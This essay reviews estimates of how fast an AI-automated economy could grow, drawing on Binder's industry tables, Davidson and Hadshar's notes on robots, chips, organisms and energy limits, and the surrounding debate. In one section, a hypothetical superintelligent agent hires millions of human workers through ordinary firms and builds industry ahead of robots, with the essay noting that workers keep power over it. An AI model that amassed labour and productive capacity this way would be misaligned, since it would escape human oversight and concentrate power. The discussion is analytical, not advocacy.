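Oil would run short much sooner than metals. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion more are recoverable. Binder estimates that a third of past oil, around 500 billion barrels, went into building the capital that now exists. Doubling that capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned in the process. Building five times as much would take at least 2,500 billion, more than remains recoverable. Natural gas could support an economy perhaps eight times the present size, and there is enough coal for far more, but burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate.

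An economy that gave up fossil fuels would have to run on electricity. Motors waste less energy than engines, so Binder assumes one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel energy. Power stations would still have to produce 42% more electricity than they do now to support the same economic output. He then recalculates growth as if a single technology supplied the whole grid.

| Source of electricity | Growth at 2023 costs | At projected 2030 costs | At projected 2035 costs |
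|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The first two options would leave factories without power at night or in calm weather. Four hours of storage wouldn't last through a night either, as Binder has since accepted, so a grid that relied mainly on solar power would probably grow more slowly than the last row shows.

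These figures make the headline estimate of 0.59 look too high for an economy without fossil fuels. Binder doubles the cost of mining and fuel to account for both poorer ores and a new electric grid, but this lowers growth only from 0.79 to 0.70. Solar with batteries would lower it to 0.45, and nuclear power to 0.50, even at 2030 costs. If delays then cut growth in the same proportion as before, it would be about 0.4 a year, with a doubling time of 20 to 22 months. His August article is closer to this than his summary table is, since it puts the doubling time of an electrified economy nearer two years than one.

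### Building time and consumption

A factory under construction ties up steel and machinery that could have been producing something. In a slow economy that costs little, but in one that doubles every year, material that lies idle for a year costs half of what it could have become. In the one-good economy, if new equipment starts work L years after it leaves the factory, the growth rate has to satisfy

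(g + d) × e^(gL) = (1 − a)/b

With the same numbers as before, a construction time of half a year lowers the growth rate from 0.75 to 0.55 per year and raises the doubling time from 11 months to 15. The same delay slows a faster-growing economy more, so construction time matters more as other obstacles to growth disappear.

Binder uses an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Materials go into a building gradually, so on average they wait about half the construction time. A six-month delay therefore implies that a building takes a year to construct. Most factories take one to two years, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night might finish in three to six months, which would make his delay too long. If buildings instead had an average delay of two years, growth at emergency utilisation would be about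 0.48 before any increase in mining costs.

Consumption has a larger effect. Binder uses a standard economic rule for how much a society that plans ahead would save:

growth with consumption = (Von Neumann growth rate − ρ)/η

Here ρ measures how much people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as they become richer. The last row of his main table matches a ρ of 0.1 and an η of 1.5. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, so the rule leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

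He considers heavy reinvestment likely because of rivalry. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second within two years. The argument applies better to countries that fear each other than to a single prosperous country, whose citizens might prefer to build houses rather than smelters.

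### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy has far too many shops and offices and far too few machine-tool factories to grow at these rates straight away. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts with a simple case that resembles Patel's desert. Investors put a share *i* of existing output into a separate automated economy each year, and it reinvests everything it makes. The time until the automated economy is as large as the old one is

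t = ln(1 + g × k/i)/g

where k is the value of the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output. If g is 0.6 and k is 3, investing 13% of output leads to the first doubling in 4.5 years, and investing 0.1% leads to it in 12.5 years. Binder's own choice of numbers gives about five and twelve years. He takes 13% because that is roughly what Americans now spend on new structures, equipment and housing. Starting with less than a hundredth as much money costs only about seven or eight years, since exponential growth soon makes up for a small start.

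Binder's fuller model divides the economy into only 71 industries, because more detailed tables would make the calculation too slow. At every moment, a planner decides which industries to expand, while keeping household consumption at its present level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important industries, because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder therefore uses utility output as a rough measure of the whole economy.

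With factories at emergency utilisation and no construction delays, utilities take 2.4 years to double the first time, 1.4 years the second time and 1.1 years the third. The table also includes those delays and consumption.

| Largest share of output invested | Average delay | First doubling | Second doubling complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 50% | Six months | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
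| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |
| 30% | Six months | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | Over 10 years |

Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't make the economy grow faster, because the factories that make machines can't expand any faster. Stripping existing buildings for parts saves a few months at most. Much of the existing stock is occupied housing, which would be of little use for building factories.

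For the first few years, such a boom might not make people feel richer. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive. Factories might employ more people until there were enough robots. The number of robots would reach about 20 million in the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth.

The model probably makes the transition too smooth. Its planner knows from the start which industries will run short, whereas real investors would find out from prices and sometimes build the wrong thing. It also assumes that automated factories work well from the first day. But heavy investment in robots and power stations might begin before full automation, which would give the transition a better starting point.

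### Production methods for robots

The estimate is conservative in one respect because it assumes robots would use the methods of 2017, which firms developed when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap. In the third part of the series, Binder asks what would happen if factories changed their methods but used only existing or past technology.

A mine without people doesn't need lunches, payroll software or offices for managers. Removing such costs raises growth to 0.88 a year, even with a more detailed set of construction delays. Factories could also adopt the practices of the best-run plants and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Durability would be worth little, because an economy that doubled every year would grow a billionfold over a machine's thirty-year life, so the machine would be a negligible part of the economy for most of that time.

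Old production methods would also become attractive again. For decades, firms have replaced workers with expensive machinery, which raises output per worker but takes more capital per tonne of product. According to Binder, the growth rate implied by the American tables has more than halved since 1947. Robots could operate an older kind of steel mill that needs fifty workers and little equipment. When his model includes methods from five different years, most heavy industries return to the oldest ones.

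Combining these changes, he estimates a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. Removing offices and canteens is the best-supported change. The others rely on evidence from small variations in wages and management, which he extends to conditions far outside what economists have observed. The comparison with 1947 is also hard to make fairly because few products have stayed the same.

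In the fourth part, Binder considers new technology, beginning with electricity. An energy system's payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. If that time is T years, energy growth is at most 1/T a year. At present, a solar-powered economy would have a payback time of about 1.6 years, counting all the supplies that go into the panels, which limits growth to 0.64 a year.

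Today's solar panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for decades. Binder designs a very light system that needs to last only one year, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines. It would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. Including panel factories and construction time, he estimates that the power supply could double about every 16 days. The design depends on solar cells that manufacturers haven't yet produced at large scale. It also uses caesium and iodine, and known reserves of both would run out within a few doublings of the world's power supply unless engineers changed the design or found new sources.

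Energy would not then be the main limit, but an economy might still be unable to double in 16 days. Even with free energy, an economy using present-day methods would grow at a rate of only about 1.5 a year, because it would still have to make machine tools and steel. Binder finds complex goods such as robots and chips much harder to analyse from basic physics.

### What a table of industries can hide

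The tables record averages, so an industry can look easy to expand even if one of its products isn't. Binder has figures for what 398 industries buy, but his figures for the capital they need cover only about 70 broader groups. He therefore assigns a chip factory the same capital per dollar of output as the rest of its group. The tables also measure inputs in dollars, which makes an essential but inexpensive material such as dysprosium look unimportant.

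Readers of the series argued about whether chip factories are such a hidden limit. Binder, who posts online as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of total capital and that extra production could make up for long waits. He acknowledged that he might have missed a bottleneck inside a larger sector.

Accounting can also distort the results. Ireland's estimated growth rate is 1.14 a year, by far the highest of the 18 countries, because multinational companies report profits there on goods they make elsewhere. Something similar could affect individual American industries. A company that designs a product at home and has it made abroad reports a lot of revenue and few machines, so its industry seems to need less capital than it does. Binder's automated economy has no foreign trade in its final growth phase and would have to make those goods itself.

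Leontief's success with steel gives some reason to trust the method, but his forecast covered five years in which the economy stayed recognisably the same. Binder applies the tables to an economy in which machinery's share of output is 16 times as large. Twice as many factories might produce more than twice as much, because large-scale production is often cheaper, or less than twice as much, because the best sites and ores are already in use. The tables can't show which effect would be stronger.

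### Possible or likely

Binder assumes that AI can already do people's work and that robots can carry out its instructions, though his August article says current systems are not close to this. He argues that physical skill would follow from general intelligence, because an AI that could do every remote job would have to master spatial reasoning and real-time control. He thinks the hardware is good enough because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, first handling radioactive material and later performing surgery. But he says remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. That could mean that even skilled operators were too slow or too expensive for ordinary work when they used mechanical hands, and a better operator might not fix that.

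In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Vasco Grilo (2026), a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces an interview with Binder by saying that Binder has shown an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. The criticism of his calculations is fair, because they include no probability that full automation will happen, that reinvestment will be heavy or that governments will allow any of it. Binder partly agrees. He writes that economists who expect slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right, but that this is a prediction about technology, not economics.

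He briefly answers several other objections. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, he expects a large gain before a bottleneck limits growth. The gain would be twentyfold if people still had to do one task in twenty. He argues that slow adoption would only postpone the explosion, and that a few years matter little when nobody knows whether the necessary AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He excludes human services because he measures physical output, not GDP. These answers are reasonable for long-run output, but a delay of a few years could still matter a great deal to people making plans for the 2030s.

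Binder also agrees with Erdil and Besiroglu that regulatory restrictions would be hard to maintain. In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, he argued that competition makes restraint unstable, because if output doubled every year, a country that started two years before a rival would have four times its production. His model of the transition, however, supports the reply that outsiders could refuse to sell a fast-growing country what it needs. Machine tools would be in short supply for the first few years, so countries that controlled them could slow a newcomer considerably until it learned to make its own.

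## How fast robots, chips and factories can be multiplied

Binder's industry averages could hide a single part that would delay everything else. More direct evidence comes from past production booms, today's robot makers and the chip industry. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) use some of this evidence in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note that they describe as rough. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, then run factories where robots build robots, and eventually build things with very small machines.

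Growth in the number of robots, chips and factories would probably start later than an intelligence explosion and go more slowly. Office work leaves plenty of records for an AI to learn from, while data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, whereas robots probably take one to four years. A developer can also run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but building millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design.

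### Human workers directed by AI

The first stage needs no new machines. Workers would carry phones or other sensors, and an AI would watch what each of them did, suggest improvements and coordinate whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10

The first factor comes from studies of how much output varies among workers in the same firm. In mostly manual jobs, a worker three standard deviations above the mean (about one in 740) produces 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. The second factor comes from differences between firms. Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. The third is a guess at how many office workers would take up manual jobs once AI did their old ones.

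The factors probably overlap, since some firms do well because they hire good workers. Twice as many workers, each twice as effective, would also have to share the same equipment. In the standard production function, quadrupling effective labour with capital fixed raises output 2.5 times, so the total gain would be about 7.6 times instead of 12. That would still be enormous, but it would be a one-time rise in the level of output, equivalent to growth of about 22% a year if it took ten years. It also depends on AI instructions turning an average bricklayer into one of the best, which nobody has demonstrated on any scale.

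### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time for the second stage in two ways. One compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of capital. (The note prints both figures as billions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) If factories made only more factories, they would produce their own value in about two years. New factories could help build the next ones, so growth would compound at a rate of 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, giving a doubling time of 1.4 years if wear is ignored. Davidson and Hadshar then allow for the cost of labour, for running day and night, and for better management by AI, which might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and arrive at a year or less.

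This method counts the capital in factories but not the mines, power stations and railways that supply them. Binder included all of those and got a similar answer. He was also one of the two people who suggested the factory method to Davidson and Hadshar, so his estimate is not a fully independent check.

Their other estimate starts from a robot's earnings. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the pace would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. That is too short, because today's price includes only a small yearly charge for the factory. Owners normally recover the cost of a factory over ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, they would have to recover it in one, so the charge per robot would be ten times as high. With a doubling time of two years, it would be five times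 as high. Builders would also need to put up factories in weeks instead of a year or two. Corrections like these raise the doubling time to one or two years, though free mental labour might then halve it.

Davidson and Hadshar trust the earnings method less. They give the result as "on the order of a year" in the main text but as a few years at the end of an appendix.

### How much learning would help

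Products usually get cheaper as their makers gain experience. In 1936, the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed per aircraft fell by about 20% each time total production doubled, so about three doublings halved it. Davidson and Hadshar apply the same kind of relationship to robots. If robots take half as much work to make, they can multiply twice as fast.

Halving the cost of computer hardware takes an estimated 1 to 2.5 doublings of production, compared with 2 to 10 for energy, 1 to 10 for chemicals, and about 3 for the economy as a whole. For robots, Davidson and Hadshar found only an estimate of 1, from an investment firm that did not publish its data, and they settle on a range of 1 to 5. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a year.

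| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years |
| 10 | 10 years |

In the second row, all later doublings, however many, would fit into the following seven and a half months. Some other limit would slow the growth before that happened.

The range from 1 to 5 is probably too optimistic for the whole system. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories and infrastructure might have a less favourable curve than robots, and in Binder's fast-growing economy, machinery and buildings matter far more than robots do. If half of all capital were buildings that never got cheaper, halving the cost of everything else would raise the growth rate by only a third, and making everything else free would at most double it. A lower price also doesn't necessarily make a factory quicker to build.

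### Aircraft, cars and China

American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 heavier ones in 1944, a sixteenfold increase in four years. This is the best example of a complex machine whose production doubled every year on average, but the aircraft industry grew by taking workers, metal and whole car plants from the rest of the economy, not by reproducing its own factories. The rest of the economy grew by only about three quarters over the same period. The surge was nearly over by 1944, when aircraft output rose just 12%.

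New plants were slow to reach full production even in wartime. Ford broke ground for its bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan, in spring 1941 but did not reach its planned rate of about one aircraft an hour until 1944. Construction itself can go much faster, as Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. But Tesla had already learned to make the same car in California, and it could buy equipment and parts from existing suppliers. In an economy that doubled every year, those suppliers would need new factories too.

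| Case | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| American military aircraft built per year, 1940–44 | 1 year |
| Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars in their boom years | About 2 years |
| Industrial robots in use, latest doubling | Under 7 years |
| Chinese economy at 10% growth | 7.3 years |

China is the only whole economy in the table. An economy growing 10% a year, the rate Patel mentioned to Erdil, would be 17 times as large after thirty years, which is just over four doublings. American aircraft production doubled that many times in four years. China could also copy foreign technology and move hundreds of millions of farm workers into factories. So the historical record supports annual doubling for an industry that can draw on a larger economy, but nothing close to that for an economy that has to supply itself.

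### How many robots there are

According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025. They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that rate, yearly installations would double about once a decade. Most of these robots are arms that repeat programmed movements, so they are much less flexible than the workers in Davidson and Hadshar's second stage.

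Humanoid robots are much rarer but are multiplying faster. The market research firm Counterpoint counted over 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year earlier (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). A rival firm counted 19,100 (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026), while a Chinese industry committee claims more than 40,000 from China alone (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). The three may define humanoids differently.

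Shipments of humanoid robots have continued to rise. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the year's total to more than 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

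Few of these humanoids do factory work. In the first half of the year, more than 60% went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics, according to 聯合新聞網's *全球機器人上半年出貨飆增三倍 陸企包辦五強* (2026). That puts fewer than 3,000 in manufacturing. The rival firm says that industrial and commercial customers took over 70%, but "commercial" could include robots that greet visitors. IT之家 reports that one theme park expects to have about 1,000 by the end of the year, while use in factories and warehouses is still at the trial stage. The boom shows that people can build humanoids quickly, but not yet that the robots can do much manufacturing themselves.

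### Doublings to one robot per worker

About 3.5 billion people have jobs. If robots lasted ten years, maintaining one per worker would require building 350 million a year.

| Starting point | Doublings to 350 million a year | Doublings if one robot replaces four workers |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, about 60,000 a year | 12.5 | 10.5 |
| Industrial robots, about 600,000 a year | 9.2 | 7.2 |

The firm behind the lower shipment count expects about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and half a million in 2030, a doubling every 16 months. At that pace, humanoid production would reach 350 million in the early 2040s, or by about 2039 if it doubled every year. Both dates assume that a pace set by small companies with plenty of available suppliers would continue until robotics became one of the world's largest industries.

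Some parts would limit robot production more than others. Suppose each robot has 30 powered joints, 3 kilograms of magnets and a 2-kilowatt-hour battery. Making 350 million robots a year would then take 0.7 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries, less than already goes into electric cars each year. It would also take about a million tonnes of magnets, perhaps four times what the world makes now. Doubling magnet production twice would be enough, but China makes most of the magnets and could restrict exports.

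The joints look harder to supply. Each needs an actuator, a motor with gears or a screw that turns its spin into a strong, controlled movement, and the robots would need over 10 billion of them a year. Carmakers already install small motors by the billion, but a robot's wrist needs precisely ground gears and bearings, which a window motor does not. The machines that grind these parts are themselves precision products, so machine tools are a likely constraint.

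In 1943, ball bearings were thought to be a bottleneck in German arms production, so American bombers attacked Schweinfurt, where factories made a large part of Germany's supply. Arms production kept rising anyway, because manufacturers used up stocks, bought bearings from Sweden and redesigned equipment to need fewer of them. But Germany only had to make up a loss, and stocks don't help for long when demand doubles every year.

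Davidson and Hadshar doubt that materials would stop growth at all. They note that the human body, a very capable machine, consists mostly of carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and other common elements. That is a good argument about the distant future, but today's engineers can't build a robot out of those elements.

### Chips

Every robot also needs computing power. Trammell and Korinek thought Nvidia's chips could support 10 million AI workers in early 2026. Supporting 3.5 billion would take 8.5 more doublings of the stock of chips, or seven years at its recent pace. By this count, the world is closer to having enough chips than enough humanoids. But if imitating a brain took a hundred times as much computation as the central estimate, chips would need nearly seven doublings on top of the 8.5 and would be further behind than humanoids.

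Many people in AI expect chip production to be the main bottleneck because it is so hard to expand. A new plant takes years to build and equip. The most advanced chips also require lithography machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of these machines. It produces a few dozen a year, and its suppliers would have to expand before it could increase production.

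Binder replies that chips need such a small share of total capital that producers could make up for long delays by building more, and a rough calculation supports this. If a chip plant takes three years to start work and the economy doubles every year, builders must now start eight times as much capacity as the economy currently needs. If chip plants would otherwise be 1% of all capital, the delay makes them cost as much as if they were 8%, and growth falls by about 7%.

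His reply is weaker for the first few years, because plants ordered after the demand arrives take three years to open, however many are ordered. Until then, AI companies can get more chips only by taking capacity from other users. In April 2025, Patel put AI's share of the most advanced chip production at about 5%, with much of the rest going to phones. Taking over all of that production would have multiplied AI's supply by 20, or a little over four doublings, without any new plants. AI's share has probably grown a good deal since then, so there is less capacity left to take over.

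Memory chips are an early example of how the time needed to build factories can limit growth. From late 2025, orders for AI servers used up so much production that memory prices rose steeply, and makers of phones and laptops had to pay more or do with less. The highest bidders could get existing chips quickly, but manufacturers couldn't build a new factory in the same year, however much buyers offered.

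If the newest lithography machines run short, factories could make older kinds of chips instead. Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 didn't need extreme ultraviolet light and was roughly a third as fast as the H100 that replaced it. Getting the same computing power from chips like that would take three times as many of them and a lot more electricity. A shortage of the newest machines would therefore set an automated economy back by one or two doublings, without capping its growth.

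### The desert factory city

Patel's desert city would need a supply of chips. Erdil objected that the chip industry "depends on tons of inputs and materials" from all over the world, and that reproducing all of it would be even harder than building another Shenzhen, the Chinese manufacturing centre. He agreed that the smallest set of industries able to reproduce itself could be much smaller than the world economy, but not as small as one city.

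The city would also be short of training data. Today's AI systems learned from text that billions of people put on the internet over three decades, and Erdil doubts that anyone could train a good one on the little text an isolated city would produce. New skills might need new data of this kind, which developers get most cheaply by having customers everywhere. He therefore expects fast growth to spread across whole countries.

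Erdil is right that the city couldn't be self-sufficient, but for a long time it wouldn't have to be. Suppose it produced $10 billion a year and spent 2% of that on imported chips. That would be $200 million, which no chip maker would notice. If the city doubled every year, its imports would reach $200 billion after ten years, a large share of the world's current chip sales, and two or three years later they would exceed that total. By then the city would produce more than the United States does now. It would need to have started its own chip industry several years earlier, and other countries would have had plenty of time to stop selling to it.

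Erdil also questions whether anyone would want such a city when they could use AI where suppliers, customers and power lines already are. Patel's desert example is useful mainly for testing what is possible. A developer in a hurry would more likely expand an existing industrial region.

### Getting round the robot factory

A superintelligent agent could design robots with simpler joints, or motors that use less rare-earth metal. It might give up the human shape, since the second stage needs only a range of machines that can jointly produce more of themselves. A self-driving delivery van, for example, is cheaper than a humanoid robot that drives one. The agent could also write better software for the 5 million industrial robots already in use, which would add useful labour without new hardware.

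Besiroglu's history of solar panels suggests a limit to what design can do. He told Patel that nobody 20 years ago had a sketch of the 2025 panel. Engineers reached it by building panels, learning from the results, and using better materials as other industries developed them. Erdil added that the world contains too much detail for anyone to work out by reasoning alone. A better designer would presumably need fewer attempts, perhaps far fewer. Neither of them offers a way to estimate how many, and the number could determine whether a design takes a month or ten years.

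An agent could get around the shortage of robots sooner by directing human workers. One percent of the world's workers is 35 million people, several hundred times the number of humanoids shipped in 2026, and they already have dexterous hands. An agent with money could hire them through ordinary firms, so it could start building before it had many robots. But people can resign, strike, talk to journalists or notice that a project makes no sense. As long as production depends on them, they keep some power over whoever is in charge. Davidson and Hadshar concede that the extra output might mean less freedom for workers.

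Governments could use the same method. The notes to Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, raise the possibility of an authoritarian state losing the race to AGI but winning the industrial one. Such a state might find it easier to move workers and seize land. The notes also suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology. A rich economy growing at 2.3% a year takes about 30 years to double, but a country that doubles its output by copying its factories gets twice as many of the same goods, without automatically getting the inventions that normally arrive over 30 years.

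### Organisms and molecular machines

Small things are quicker to build because they have more surface for their volume, so they can take in material faster relative to their weight. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect machines to shrink as engineers look for faster ways to reproduce them. The last stage in the podcast notes is "atomically precise manufacturing", which means placing individual atoms or molecules where the design requires them.

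Living things show how fast replication can be. Some bacteria double within hours, and rats can double in about six weeks. Fruit flies, which have brains, muscles, eyes and wings, could double in a little over a day if every egg survived. They take seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become 202 in eight days.

Davidson and Hadshar check whether robots could reach such speeds before they ran out of energy. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that hits the Earth and ran on 100 watts each, like a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times the 100,000 humanoids the two start from, or about 30 doublings. Extending the learning curves that far shortens the doubling time from a year to a few days in the cautious case and a few hours in the middle one. In the optimistic case it falls below a second, a result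 implausible enough to cast doubt on extending any of the curves over 30 doublings.

The organisms are strong evidence that no law of physics prevents a complicated object from copying itself in days. Flies eat food that other organisms have made, much as the desert city would buy chips. But duckweed, a small floating plant, needs only light, air, water and dissolved minerals, and it can double in about two days.

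They are much weaker evidence that anyone could engineer a useful fast replicator. Evolution had billions of years and vast numbers of failures. It produced organisms that copy themselves and make a limited range of soft or brittle materials, whereas an industrial economy also needs steel beams, motors and chips. Davidson and Hadshar add that nobody can program a fly to carry out arbitrary instructions. A replicator that could make everything in a modern economy would have to be far more versatile than a fly, and the extra machinery might make it slower to copy.

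An agent could start by modifying organisms that already exist. Drug companies have made human insulin in bacteria and yeast for decades, and an agent better at biology than we are might get these microbes to produce plastics, fuels or parts of electronic devices. That would relieve some shortages, but it would not replace steel mills.

Drexler went much further in *Nanosystems* (1992), which analysed tiny mechanical factories that would hold reactive molecules in position and join them one at a time. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that the "fingers" of such a machine would be too fat for the space available and would stick to the atoms they held. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already assemble molecules precisely. Cells prove that molecular machinery can work in water with biological materials. But nobody has built the dry, hard,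 general-purpose version, so there is no production record from which to estimate its speed or its date, and any forecast that depends on it is a guess. An agent that did build it could skip most of the doublings above.

### Energy, heat and land

Binder allows about 1 kilowatt for a robot and 12 for a server with eight chips. At one robot and one chip per worker, 3.5 billion of each would use nearly 9 billion kilowatts, about two and a half times the world's present electricity supply. The factories, mines and buildings around them would need additional power.

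Heat would become a problem sooner than fuel. People now use about 20 trillion watts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Using a hundred times as much would warm the Earth about as strongly as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, even if the power came from nuclear reactors that emitted none. Solar panels largely avoid this, because the sunlight they use would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, but they take up space. The figures below assume that panels turn 20% of the light into electricity.

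| Limit | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on a tenth of all land | 30 | 5 |
| Waste heat from fuels or reactors matches doubled carbon dioxide | 100 | 7 |
| Solar panels on all land | 300 | 8 |
| All sunlight that reaches the surface | 5,000 | 12 |

Davidson and Hadshar's 100 trillion robots would need solar panels on about half the Earth's surface, which is more than all its land. Output could keep growing for a while after energy use stopped growing, if each unit of energy produced more, and expansion into space would raise the limits. An economy that was already close to the limits when robots took over would have less time to accelerate and would never reach the highest growth rates.

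Exponential growth on Earth must therefore stop. Everyone in this debate accepts that, but they disagree about how many times the economy will double first. Someone who expects chip plants, permits or the last tasks still done by humans to hold up growth may expect one or two doublings. Binder's estimates for ores cover an economy up to ten times the present size, which is a little over three doublings. Five doublings would make the economy 32 times as large and, at today's energy efficiency, would require solar panels on a tenth of the world's land.
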